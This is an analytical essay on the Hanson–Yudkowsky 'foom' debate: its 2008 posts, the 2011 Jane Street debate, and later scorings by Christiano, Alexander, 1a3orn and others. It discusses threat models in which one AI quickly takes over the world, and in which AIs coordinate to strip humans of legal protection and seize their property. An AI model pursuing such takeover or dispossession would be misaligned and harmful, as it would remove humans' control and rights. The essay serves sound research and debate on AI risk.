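By the next day, Yudkowsky had stopped describing Hanson's agents as slow. He replied with a better objection, that Hanson was still leaving out AIs that enlarge their own brains and redesign their own software. He expected these changes to have much sharper effects than extra speed. He also conceded that AIs are otherwise more like the agents in economic models than people are.

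Hanson thought his market in mind parts already covered enlargement and redesign. It could, if AIs buy most of their improvements from one another, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that redesigns itself and so buys little. Hanson's models are useful for estimating how fast a whole economy grows if machines replace workers. They can't show whether one machine will become far more capable than the others unless someone first specifies how much it gains from each redesign.

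### Whether AIs would keep the laws that protect humans

Even if no single AI pulls ahead, a whole economy of AIs might decide it has no use for people. Hanson gave his reason for thinking that human property would be safe in "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, and added to it over the next two days. His argument runs as follows:

1. Large groups of strangers cooperate because fighting destroys the resources they want, and because institutions such as property law enforce deals that benefit both sides.
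2. Ems and AIs would want to trade with one another, so they would need such institutions too.
3. Humans would own property under the same institutions.
4. Ems or AIs who robbed or killed humans would put at risk the rules that keep the peace among themselves.
5. They would therefore leave humans alone, even if humans no longer did any useful work.

He expected that if a few "ancients" from our time owned most of the future's income, others would stop enforcing the ancients' rights. But he thought more limited rights, such as ownership of land or sunlight, would survive and give them a tiny share of an enormous income. If the economy were a million times as large as today's, for instance, 0.1% of it would be a thousand times current world output.

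Yudkowsky thought AIs could keep the peace among themselves and still get rid of humans:

1. People keep agreements partly because evolution gave them a sense of honour. Without it, he argued, police who now stop buses to collect bribes would shoot the passengers and take everything, unless they expected to rob them again.
2. AIs would lack this restraint unless someone built it into them.
3. They would also be better at coordinating than people, since an AI could watch all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code.
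4. To such minds, humans would be extremely slow and defenceless, and would contribute nothing.
5. AIs would therefore agree to cut humans out of the legal system and keep the rest of it.

On 8 December Yudkowsky wrote, accurately, that Hanson expected AIs to respect the old laws for fear of losing their own protection. Hanson represented Yudkowsky's argument less accurately. Yudkowsky had said that a global economy of truly selfish humans would collapse, or at least need far more policing. Hanson took this to be why Yudkowsky feared even an AI boom spread over the whole economy, and replied that economists know how selfish creatures can cooperate. Yudkowsky answered that he feared such a boom because AIs "would have no trouble coordinating". His earlier remark was about selfish humans, who can't watch everyone who might betray them. MIRI printed a reply from Hanson, but it dealt only with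 the improvement of minds.

Both men thought selfish AIs could cooperate on a large scale. They disagreed about whether AIs could exclude humans without damaging the rules they shared. Hanson thought doing so would be "far from easy", and asked why Yudkowsky assumed that any AI not designed to be friendly would be completely selfish.

Shulman had already written in November that most genocides of the past hundred years involved murdering and robbing an unusually prosperous minority. If so, fear of weakening the law has often failed to protect people who are easy to single out. Hanson replied that war was rare and becoming rarer. One reader of *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* wanted "extremely strong arguments" before relying on human property rights. Another, whom Hanson had addressed as Cameron, warned that economists study human behaviour and may overestimate how far their results apply outside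 it.

On 9 December Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain how a poor majority of AIs would reject the claims of a few rich ancients, including what the AIs would be thinking and how they would replace the law. This was a good question, because AIs that can agree to cancel a large claim might also agree to cancel a small one. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it, but the ebook doesn't include one.

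His position can be consistent if the AIs would lose income by breaking the law. Suppose that seizing human property would cost them 1% of their income, because they would trust one another's promises less. They would then gain by seizing it if humans were entitled to half of all income, but lose if humans were entitled to only 0.1%. The protection fails if the AIs can make an exception for humans alone and each AI is sure that nobody will ever extend the exception to it, because seizing the property could then cost them almost nothing.

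AIs that can become obsolete, as the Alices did, may have reason to doubt this. An AI that expects newer ones to overtake it would want the law to protect owners who are slow and no longer useful. But an AI that can keep redesigning itself has less to fear from newer ones, and so less reason to defend humans' property.

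## Why their own rules for disagreement did not settle it

By 10 December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued for four weeks and their forecasts still differed, even though both held that honest, rational people who know each other's opinions should not go on disagreeing. Hanson had published papers on the subject.

### Aumann's theorem

This view goes back to a short proof in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) by the game theorist Robert Aumann. He considered two people with the same priors, meaning that they would give every claim the same probability before seeing any evidence. Each then learns different things and arrives at a new probability for some event. Aumann proved that if these new probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

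Suppose one bag has twice as many red balls as blue, another has twice as many blue as red, and someone tosses a coin to pick one. Ann privately draws a red ball and puts it back, so she thinks there is a 67% chance that it's the mostly red bag. Bob then privately draws a blue ball, so he thinks the chance is 33%. If they tell each other only these figures, Ann can work out that Bob drew blue and Bob can work out that Ann drew red, so they agree on 50%.

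Hanson and Tyler Cowen applied this result to ordinary arguments in their paper "Are Disagreements Honest?". In a passage quoted on Econlib, they wrote that someone's opinion is "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They thought the theory covered disputes about anything from the age of a car to quantum mechanics, but acknowledged that Aumann had needed many strong assumptions.

The strongest assumption is that both people start with the same probability. If Ann had begun at 80% and Bob at 50%, the red ball and the blue ball would cancel out, leaving Ann at 80% and Bob at 50%. Ann must also know that Bob draws the right conclusion from what he sees. If he might have misjudged the colour or made an arithmetic mistake, she learns less from his 33%.

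Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, asked when rational people could have different priors. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether a new café will survive, only because one inherited a gene that makes people optimistic. Which sister got the gene was a matter of chance and had nothing to do with cafés. If both accept this, the optimist has no reason to prefer her starting point to her sister's. Hanson argued that to keep it, she would need reason to think that whatever gave her that starting point was much better at tracking the truth. He concluded that people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

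This argument is less secure than Aumann's proof. The essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls it "not clearly right", though worth careful thought. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson wrote that his paper had been rejected eight times and had received only 17 citations in twelve years, and that he thought it was greatly underrated.

The 2008 debate did not meet Aumann's conditions, because Hanson had to guess how likely Yudkowsky thought a sudden takeover was, and the two were describing slightly different events. They also had something close to a dispute about the origins of their priors. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had tested on past growth, while Yudkowsky doubted that experience with humans would carry over to AIs. Under Hanson's own theory, two rational people can keep different priors if they disagree about which background is the better guide.

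### Premises first or conclusion first

They also disagreed about how to argue. In the comments under "Observing Optimization", Yudkowsky said they had run into the same "clash of styles" at Oxford. He settled premises in order, while Hanson, he thought, jumped straight to the disagreement and worked backwards to the premises that differed. Yudkowsky worried that this would encourage rationalisation, because people who begin with a conclusion tend to look for premises that support it. He added that to make it impossible to agree to disagree, they might have to structure their debate differently from the usual internet debate.

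Hanson compared his method to how he listens to a talk. He waits for the speaker's main point and then objects only to what matters for it, rather than interrupting at every questionable claim. He said he would be very surprised if everything Yudkowsky had written so far mattered for their main disagreement.

Both methods had drawbacks. Yudkowsky's led him to spend a whole post on the first replicator, a subject on which Hanson agreed with him about everything important. Hanson's required him to know Yudkowsky's main argument before Yudkowsky had given it, so he wrote summaries that Yudkowsky did not accept. Neither changed his habits much. On 7 December Yudkowsky was still asking Hanson to take two questions about insights "separately, in order". Three days later Hanson complained that when people asked him to return to the core of the argument, there was "just not much there".

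Hanson's method worked well the one time Yudkowsky tried it. On 11 December, Yudkowsky posted a list of his conclusions that corrected two of Hanson's larger misunderstandings of his position, about the speed of a foom and the source of an AI's values. If Yudkowsky had posted the list in November, Hanson could have spent the month arguing with the position Yudkowsky actually held.

Ann and Bob also exchange only conclusions, but Ann can learn from Bob's 33% because she knows exactly how he reached it. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky knew exactly how the other had reached his conclusions. They needed to exchange conclusions early, to find out where they differed, and then explain the reasons behind them.

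### True rejections

On 6 December, in "Is That Your True Rejection?", Yudkowsky asked whether people's stated reasons for disagreeing are their real ones. Some people told him they had no reason to believe him because he had no PhD. He suspected that they had rejected his ideas immediately for sounding like science fiction or a cult, and had then looked for a respectable reason. If so, getting a PhD would not change their minds, and they would say that plenty of people have PhDs.

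Yudkowsky's main example was Eric Drexler, who wrote about molecular nanotechnology. Critics asked for technical details or told him to come back with a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the details and earned the degree, but Yudkowsky had not heard that any of these critics changed their minds. He said his own institute had had the same experience when it supported software development and appointed a professor as director of research. Only the support of famous people, such as the investor Peter Thiel, had seemed to help.

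Yudkowsky then argued that when people who try to be rational still disagree after the first exchange, the real sources of the disagreement are probably hard to explain or hard to admit. He listed nine, including specialist knowledge, intuitions that are difficult to put into words, professional habits of thought, and self-deception out of pride. He suggested that people could openly ask each other about intuitions and professional habits, but should leave the embarrassing possibilities to the other person's conscience. In his experience, conversations got worse very quickly when people psychoanalysed each other in public.

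Hanson replied that there need not be a single true objection, because many factors can contribute to an estimate, including whether someone has a PhD or whether people with PhDs have checked his claims. He also thought Yudkowsky should care more about experts who could build on his work than about the average person.

Hanson's point weakens the Drexler example. A critic who gave Drexler's ideas a 1% chance might sincerely raise this to 3% after seeing the details and the degree. His objection would have been genuine, even though he would still reject the ideas and Drexler would notice no difference. The same applies to Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky's abstractions were unvetted. Vetting could have made Hanson take them more seriously without making him expect a foom.

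### The coin example

Yudkowsky returned to Aumann's theorem on 10 December in "The Mechanics of Disagreement". In his example, you and another person have separate evidence about how a fair coin landed. You put the probability of heads at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. After hearing your estimate, the other person puts it at 25%, or 1 to 3.

If he took your evidence at full strength and still arrived at 25%, his own evidence must point strongly the other way. To turn your odds of 4 to 1 into his 1 to 3, he needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 12, since 4/12 is 1/3. You should then accept his 25%, because it is based on everything either of you knows.

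But he may not trust you that much. Suppose you thought your arguments favored the claim by 40 to 1, and you cut this to 4 to 1 because you know you make mistakes. He might think you should have cut it to 2 to 1. His answer of 25% then implies that his own evidence was 1 to 6. If you still believe yours is 4 to 1, your combined odds should be 4 to 6, or 40%.

The ebook gives 57% here, which doesn't follow from the odds beside it. Yudkowsky multiplies 2 to 1 by 1 to 6 and gets 2 to 6, but that is 25%, the other person's answer. The figure of 57% would be correct if the other person had ignored your evidence completely:

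| Weight he gave your evidence | What his 25% implies about his own | Your new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1 to 12 | 25% |
| 2 to 1 | 1 to 6 | 40% |
| None | 1 to 3 | 57% |

So the same reply of 25% can justify very different responses, depending on how much you think the person who gave it trusted you. None of this involves meeting halfway. Yudkowsky warned against changing your mind in return for a concession from the other side, since people should change their minds only to make their own beliefs more accurate.

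You and the person you disagree with may also disagree about how much to discount your evidence. You know more about how you reached your view, but you also have more reason to overrate it. Yudkowsky thought that arguments about this usually end in "psychoanalysis and noise". He listed three reasons people give for continuing to disagree: the other person's arguments are clearly flawed, the other person clearly hasn't taken their arguments into account, or the other person is clearly overconfident. He noted that creationists use all three against scientists.

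Hanson saw a further problem. If Bob knew that Ann would keep disagreeing with him only when he had clearly made one of these three mistakes, he would infer from her persistence that he had made one, and he would back down. So if Ann relies on the three reasons, she must also assume that Bob doesn't think she is that careful. She might think, for example, that he would attribute her persistence to stubbornness.

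Each man had some grounds for saying that the other had not taken his arguments into account. Hanson had misstated how an AI would get its values, and Yudkowsky had described Hanson's emulations as no faster than people. These mistakes gave each a fair reason to discount the other's opinion, though not to ignore it.

### The debate at Jane Street Capital

In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated for about ninety minutes at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street Capital. According to Hanson, the motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, the first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The motion was weaker than the claim they had argued about in 2008, because it could be true even if no AI took over the world, as long as the first movers gained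 a much larger share of the world than Britain did through the industrial revolution.

Yudkowsky began by arguing that people use intelligence to make all their technology, so changing intelligence should matter more than any single invention. He expected a small team to build an AI that could reprogram itself, "a brain in a box in a basement", by combining a few new insights with published ones. Hanson began by granting that Yudkowsky might be right and that somebody should work on the possibility, and disputed only how likely it was. He compared the team in the basement to Captain Nemo, who invents submarines and undersea cities with a few helpers on an island, and said that real innovation doesn't happen that way.

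Yudkowsky called their disagreement "really quite embarrassing" because they both knew Aumann's theorem and should have agreed by then. He then immediately asked whether AI would look more like the rise of human intelligence or the industrial revolution, the same question they had debated in November 2008.

Some of the old confusion was gone. When Yudkowsky objected again to calling farming, industry and AI all "singularities", he proposed treating an intelligence explosion as a possible member of the class of "economic growth mode changeovers", and Hanson said "OK". They did not repeat their quarrels over "unfriendly" and "total war". Hanson also granted that one of his own earlier cases, in which a brain is emulated when computers are already cheap, fitted Yudkowsky's fears better. Yudkowsky restated this as a sharp threshold, where a slightly better method turns a useless emulation into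 a working one. Hanson answered "Exactly", although he thought it relatively unlikely that computers would be cheap enough by then.

Other problems came back. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson seemed to be "equivocating" between claiming that nothing far more capable than a human mind was within reach and claiming that many groups would reach it together. An audience member cleared up part of this by asking whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the world. Hanson had "no doubt" that it could, and thought one the size of a mobile phone probably could too. So he accepted that such minds were possible, and was arguing about how people would come to build them.

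Another audience member asked whether a faster rise from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local takeoff more likely. Hanson said it depended on the speed of everything else, since a year is a long time in an economy that doubles every month. Both men agreed that it would if other speeds were held constant. The questioner suggested that this was why the number of insights mattered, since many small ones take longer to accumulate. Hanson agreed and added, "And they leak." The exchange connected Hanson's views on architecture with his views on locality, a link that Yudkowsky had apparently taken for equivocation.

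Hanson and Yudkowsky still used "architecture" and "content" differently, but Hanson now acknowledged the difference. He granted that a head could hold far more powerful "stuff", most of which he would call content and Yudkowsky might call architecture. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson replied that they could do many jobs, even in laboratories. This did not address whether they could discover things, the ability Yudkowsky's argument depended on.

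Hanson's post in July gave the main question as how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He listed six reasons that Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful ones, with his replies:

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | This could come from clever people marrying each other, or from general differences in brain chemistry |
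| People make many known errors in reasoning | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and the errors may do little harm in real choices |
| Humans dominate chimpanzees | Humans built up culture, and chimpanzees could not copy it |
| Chimpanzees can't work as scientists | People with low IQs can't either, yet there is no reason to think their brains lack a special structure |
| The invention of science sped up many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with one another, and no change to the brain |
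| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture and share little | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

Several of these replies only offer another possible explanation. For example, clever people marrying each other could explain why abilities go together, but Hanson did not show that it does. Such alternatives weaken Yudkowsky's evidence but do not prove that powerful insights are rare. Hanson based that claim mainly on the history of innovation and on AI itself, where he thought most successes had come from cheaper hardware and from combining many small contributions.

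Hanson reported that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and favoured Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Yudkowsky lost thirteen votes and Hanson lost seven, so the larger change was towards having no opinion, and the number of people who took a side fell from 85 to 65. Hanson welcomed this on the night, telling the audience, "You should be undecided." The moderator called the count "highly unscientific". Hanson, who put "won" in quotation marks, thought the result probably reflected little on him, because contrarians usually win such debates.

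### Whether they simply disagreed

The two men may also have understood each other well enough and simply disagreed. The 2011 debate offers good evidence for this. Yudkowsky gave a fair account of Hanson's position in his closing remarks, when he said the dispute depended on whether intelligence comes in many small pieces that different groups develop, and on whether a project with a small lead would still be doing only a small share of the world's thinking about AI. In July, Hanson gave a fair account of Yudkowsky's position, describing how one team's AI might search for new insights more efficiently than all the other teams together, and then use each insight to find the next.

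But they did not always keep to these accounts. In June 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that farming and industry were Hanson's "one true analogy", and that Hanson thought a crowded, competitive future of poor AIs was inevitable and not worth fighting. Hanson rejected this in "Foom Debate, Again" in February 2013, saying that he knew of no law the next transition had to obey, and that past ones gave only a "useful, if weak" starting point. In the same post he described Yudkowsky's AI as taking over in a short time, "e.g., a weekend", although Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that his argument would still work if it took two years.

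The simpler reading is right about the central question. By 2011 both knew they were arguing about whether a few powerful insights remained for one team to find, and a misunderstanding about words does not explain why their answers differed. The simpler reading is less convincing about how seriously each took the other's answer, because each still sometimes described the other's view as more extreme than it was, which made it easier to discount.

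The embarrassment Yudkowsky mentioned would remain even if the two simply disagreed, because Aumann's theorem is about people who understand each other's opinions perfectly. They could have tested how much they trusted each other by each giving a probability, hearing the other's, and giving a new one. On stage Yudkowsky spoke of "very strong reason" to expect a local explosion and Hanson of "a small chance", and neither said how far the other's opinion had moved him.

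## How later readers described and scored the two positions

Hanson and Yudkowsky left their debate unresolved. Some later readers summarized it, some named a winner, and one checked the predictions in the ebook. These readers could see what had happened in AI after 2008, but they had to decide how statements from that year applied to systems that nobody had built at the time.

### Summaries from 2013

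The ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky includes a 56-page summary by Kaj Sotala, who arranged the arguments from 2008 and 2011 by topic. The statistician Olle Häggström called the summary "competent and fair" in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), but saw little point in including it alongside the debate.

Häggström found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing through most of the book, though he did not know who was right and thought both might be badly wrong. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as an AI that becomes able to take over the world within perhaps weeks or hours. This description matches what Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December 2008, but leaves out his statement ten days later that two years would be enough.

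Häggström thought the two men differed most in how they reasoned. Hanson relied on induction, finding a past trend and extending it, while Yudkowsky used more deduction, reasoning from causes to what might happen for the first time. This description fits Hanson's growth series well, and Häggström objected that the series had too few data points and too little explanation behind it. It fits Hanson's case against a local foom less well, because most of the fifteen factors he listed there are causes.

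In a footnote, Häggström compared Hanson to people who deny climate change by pointing to one series of temperatures and ignoring the physics. He called the comparison grossly unfair to Hanson and even more unfair to climate scientists, whose models are far better tested than Yudkowsky's.

Häggström also had doubts about Yudkowsky. In "Surprised by Brains", one of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky imagined an argument between two observers who had never seen intelligence, about what the new creatures called humans might do. Häggström took one observer to be Yudkowsky and the other to be a caricature of Hanson. He enjoyed the dialogue, which shows that unprecedented things do happen, but it reminded him of pseudoscientists who say that people laughed at Galileo too.

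Häggström's more serious doubt was about Engelbart. If writing takes up 2% of a researcher's time, even a perfect word processor speeds up research by only about 2%. If thinking takes up 90% and an AI can do it instantly, research becomes ten times faster, and the other 10% then limits any further speedup. Häggström asked whether 2% and 90% really differed in kind, since both improvements eventually reach a limit. An AI might find ways to speed up the remaining work, but he wondered why the users of a word processor couldn't do the same. He wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had fully answered this.

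Yudkowsky's 2008 remark about a tool that "was itself a mind" partly fills the gap Häggström found, since a mind can take over further tasks. But the gap remains for work that has to wait for an experiment or a factory.

He also warned against introducing the idea with Yudkowsky's oldest illustration, from 1996, in which AIs do the research on computer chips, so each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the last. An intelligent listener can easily find a flaw in this and leave thinking he has refuted the whole idea. Yudkowsky had distanced himself from the argument in 2008, though three weeks later he used a similar one as a deliberately unrealistic example.

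The economist Bryan Caplan sided with Hanson, writing on Econlib (2013) that a superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, if it arrived at all. Hanson did expect a decentralised transition, but he also expected the world economy to end up doubling every week to month, which is gradual only compared with a foom.

Caplan was surprised that Hanson took superintelligence seriously in the first place, and gave two reasons for doubt:

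- Clever people don't become cleverer as they get older, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence.
- Processes that reinforce themselves eventually level off.

He reduced Yudkowsky's position to "This time it's different" and his own to "I'll believe it when I see it".

Caplan's summary of Yudkowsky would probably fail Caplan's own ideological Turing test, which requires stating a view as well as its supporters can. Yudkowsky had explained why he expected this time to be different, starting from the same observation Caplan makes, that people can't redesign their brains. Yudkowsky had also agreed that returns would diminish, but only some way past human intelligence. So neither of Caplan's reasons counts against Yudkowsky's view unless returns diminish sooner than Yudkowsky expected.

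Some commenters replied to Caplan that people do make themselves more intelligent, through study, writing and computers. Others accepted that people can't, but argued that a program able to edit its own code could. Only the second reply is Yudkowsky's, as the first is closer to Hanson's view that better tools have long helped people make better tools.

### Christiano and the "gradualist torch"

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander introduced the debate to a new audience in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In his version, Hanson thought AI would develop gradually, as farming and industry did, with many people inventing things over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built human-like AIs, more computing power and the AIs' own abilities would quickly take them to superintelligence, in anywhere from a few hours to a few years.

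Alexander's range of times for Yudkowsky is more accurate than Häggström's because it includes the two-year version. But Alexander ranks more computing power first among the causes, whereas Yudkowsky in 2008 would have put better design first. His account of Hanson is right about the many inventors but misleading about speed, because industry took a long time to spread and Hanson argued that the next transition would be far faster.

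Alexander also thought Hanson's position had become less relevant, because Hanson had expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains ("ems") and machine learning had progressed much faster. This counts against Hanson's forecast about ems but affects his other arguments less, since neither his growth forecast nor his reasons for expecting AI projects to share their advances depended on them.

According to Alexander, the "gradualist torch" had passed to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added others. Christiano predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

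By that measure, Hanson's own forecast could count as a fast takeoff. Suppose the new machine economy doubles every month and begins at 1% of the size of an old economy that doubles every 20 years. It catches up with the old one in under seven months, so world output doubles within a year, after growing only about 15% in the previous four years. A slower changeover, like the one Hanson fitted to the industrial revolution, might change the result. Hanson was a gradualist mainly about who would gain, while Christiano's prediction is about how fast the whole economy speeds up.

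Christiano and Hanson also differ in confidence. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, while Hanson had put the chance of a sudden takeover by one AI below 1%. These are different events, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but someone who gives a fast takeoff a one in three chance has good reason to prepare for it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued at length about chimpanzees, as Hanson and Yudkowsky had. By Alexander's account, a chimpanzee has about four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human about four times as many as a chimpanzee, but the first increase changed little while the second led to spaceships. Hanson attributed the difference to a one-time gain from culture. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could still bring a huge improvement. Alexander compared this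 to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions. Christiano expected AI companies to have made the easy improvements already, because they do try to make their products useful.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution had not selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected brains for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people, and those brains turned out to be general enough for nuclear physics. He accepted that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim directly at general ability, but did not see why it had to be smooth.

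Alexander gave an example of how progress can be smooth on one measure and sudden in its effects. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but nobody can measure it well. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark. In the year it rises from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. A historian who later finds the right measure will draw a steady curve through both years. Hanson and Yudkowsky had run into the problem of which measure to use in November 2008, when Hanson looked for speed-ups in output and Yudkowsky said he was trying to measure how fast a process finds new designs.

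Christiano compared AI with farming, industry, ships and chess programs, and Yudkowsky compared it with nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and the first humans. Alexander called this "reference class tennis". He noted that Yudkowsky wanted to reason about how self-improvement works instead of arguing by analogy, but kept returning to the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano convinced Alexander not to give that comparison much weight.

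### Yudkowsky's claim to have come off better

In 2021 Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that events since the debate had favored him over Hanson, and that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than Yudkowsky's own view was. He said Hanson had not expected anything like GPT-3 to exist and had thought developers would have to train AIs separately for many domains. Yudkowsky remembered replying that people can design cars without having a part of the brain for it.

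In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a writer known as 1a3orn searched the ebook for this reply, using the terms "car", "automobile" and "cortex", and did not find it. The nearest match was Yudkowsky's comparison with toasters and dishwashers. There he predicts that an AI with human-level skill in one demanding field will have many other skills too, not that its design will be simple. Yudkowsky may have made the car argument in a comment that MIRI left out, or somewhere else, but the ebook does not support his memory of the debate.

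His account of Hanson has more support. It fits Hanson's "pure fantasy" remark about raw data and the right architecture, as well as his 2017 reply about AlphaGo Zero.

The evidence Yudkowsky cited against Hanson also led him to revise part of his own argument. He wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a general system needs and how quickly such systems improve with more computing power. In 2008 he had expected fast progress to come from self-improvement, but he could now imagine AI reaching or passing human level in interesting ways without improving itself, and people living with such systems for a while before any foom.

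Others objected to how Yudkowsky kept score. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, argued that Yudkowsky implied he had a good record without having made forecasts that anyone could mark right or wrong. Jotto999 disagreed with Hanson on several points, but thought the debate too vague to show much about either man's forecasting skill, because a supporter of Yudkowsky could count any impressive new AI in his favour.

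The comments under that post contain some of the most careful scoring. Zack M. Davis found a prediction that can be scored with almost no interpretation. Hanson had written that AIs able to read and use Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, should be feasible "well before" AIs able to use random human writing. Language models learned from ordinary writing first, so Hanson was wrong. But Davis warned that most of the debate needs more interpretation. He thought it was almost as easy to decide afterwards that events were less surprising under one view as to find excuses for a view one already holds.

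Daniel Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky's claim was correct. He wrote that ems were unlikely to come first, that subcontractors were unlikely to build AI from specialised parts as they would a fighter jet, and that AI would probably arrive in the 2020s or 2030s and matter enormously. The first two points count against Hanson's expectations. The last does not distinguish the two men, because in 2008 both expected AI to have an enormous impact.

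Christiano, also commenting there, gave a split verdict:

- Yudkowsky had been unusually right, and Hanson unusually wrong, about how soon AI would make progress.
- Yudkowsky had been right to expect general methods to beat methods engineered for each field.
- Yudkowsky looked worse on whether a small group could quickly take over the world. AI projects now cost billions of dollars, and Christiano found the idea of nine people doing it "even more improbable and crazy" than in 2008.

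He later added that, over all the disagreements of 2008, Yudkowsky's view seemed better.

Part of Christiano's first point concerns a different debate. He was criticising Hanson's forecast of about 300 years, which Hanson had based on asking researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability. Melanie Mitchell, who studies reasoning by analogy, had estimated that her field had come 5% of the way in 20 years, a pace at which the whole distance would take 400 years. Christiano tried ten of the letter puzzles used in her field on an OpenAI model, and it got nine right. This result is good evidence against Hanson's method. But in November 2008 Hanson had written that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, so the 300-year forecast doesn't show who did better in that year's debate.

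Christiano's third point led to a long exchange with habryka, a developer of LessWrong, who thought small teams could still lead. He recalled that OpenAI had perhaps 30 people when it released GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3. Christiano estimated that well under ten people had worked on GPT-2, and probably on GPT-3 too, depending on how one counted shared infrastructure. He pointed out that neither model had come close to taking over the world. Ten months later Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as evidence against his view.

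Team size matters for the "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky described in 2011. It matters less for the 2008 question of whether the gains would stay inside one project, because a company with thousands of employees is still one project. Christiano's better evidence on that question was that many laboratories had roughly equally good methods and none had pulled far ahead.

Ben Garfinkel, who has criticized the long-run growth data, also gave each side some credit in 2022. He thought Hanson had been wrong to like Cyc and had overrated the need for many different modules, but was closer to the truth in stressing computing power and content, "i.e. data". He found it hard to defend the idea that a few programmers with mid-2000s computers could have found some deep insights and built an AI that took over the world.

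Garfinkel's "i.e." equates content with data, which is a large change from Hanson's meaning. Content in Hanson's sense is part of a system, while data is what the system learns from. The two are related, since training a language model turns data into content, but Yudkowsky also expected his AI to learn from a huge supply of data. The importance of data therefore favours Hanson only to the extent that the data carries knowledge people had already worked out.

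Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions they disagreed about and agreed on one bet, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, at about two to one, and Christiano had said in advance that the result would be mostly noise.

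### The 2023 audit

1a3orn took every prediction in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* from the ebook to avoid picking only convenient examples, and kept only those on which the following 15 years had provided strong evidence. 1a3orn then judged which man's followers would have been more surprised by events. The table gives the results, with each prediction worded so that Yudkowsky would agree and Hanson would not.

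| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky clearly right |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky looks right, but both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson clearly right |
| Improvements to one AI project won't help others much | Hanson clearly right |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson right |
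| Human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture | Too unclear to call, perhaps slightly favouring Hanson |
| Simple architectures will generalise very well | Yudkowsky probably never predicted this in the debate |

1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a tie to a large win for Hanson. Weighting Cyc heavily might make it a tie. The audit also led 1a3orn to endorse Hanson's rule of relying on abstractions that have already made successful predictions, because economic theory had led Hanson to expect that AI designs would converge and that developers would benefit from one another's work.

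The verdict on Cyc is the best supported, and Hanson had partly conceded the point by 2011, when he wrote that Cyc might have too little content or the wrong kind. The verdict on sharing improvements is also well supported, because improvements to the transformer help with speech and images as well as language. Yudkowsky had expected differences between AI designs to keep improvements from spreading, but designs have become more alike.

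Yudkowsky guessed in December 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of that year, or perhaps one from 1996. According to 1a3orn, nearly all progress since then has depended on more computing power. AlexNet, an image-recognition program, marked a turning point in 2012. Its developers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in training doubled every six months, an increase of about 65,000-fold.

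But Hanson gets most of the credit for a July 2011 remark that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to use old methods "more vigorously". Several of the Yudkowsky quotations come from his 2013 report on the economics of self-improvement. Hanson said little about computing power in 2008, as the audit partly acknowledges. So this row compares positions the two men set out over five years, some after the debate had ended.

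Readers also disagreed about how much the evidence shows. One argued that sending today's research papers back to 2008 would have led to rapid progress on the computers of the time, and that sending today's chips without the papers would have helped less. Another said that better algorithms had recently contributed more than extra computing power. Cunningham and colleagues later estimated that algorithmic efficiency and the computing power for experiments had grown at about the same rate. That estimate is consistent with algorithms being important, but it doesn't support the claim that they matter much more than computing power.

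1a3orn compared AlphaGo Zero with later systems on how much they relied on human knowledge. DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, where players can't see the whole map, needed human games to get started. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. Google's "PaLM 2 Technical Report" credits 18 people for work on data, more than it credits for work on the model's architecture. Whether this favours Hanson depends on whether language models or systems like AlphaGo Zero are the better guide to future AI, and 1a3orn was unsure which are.

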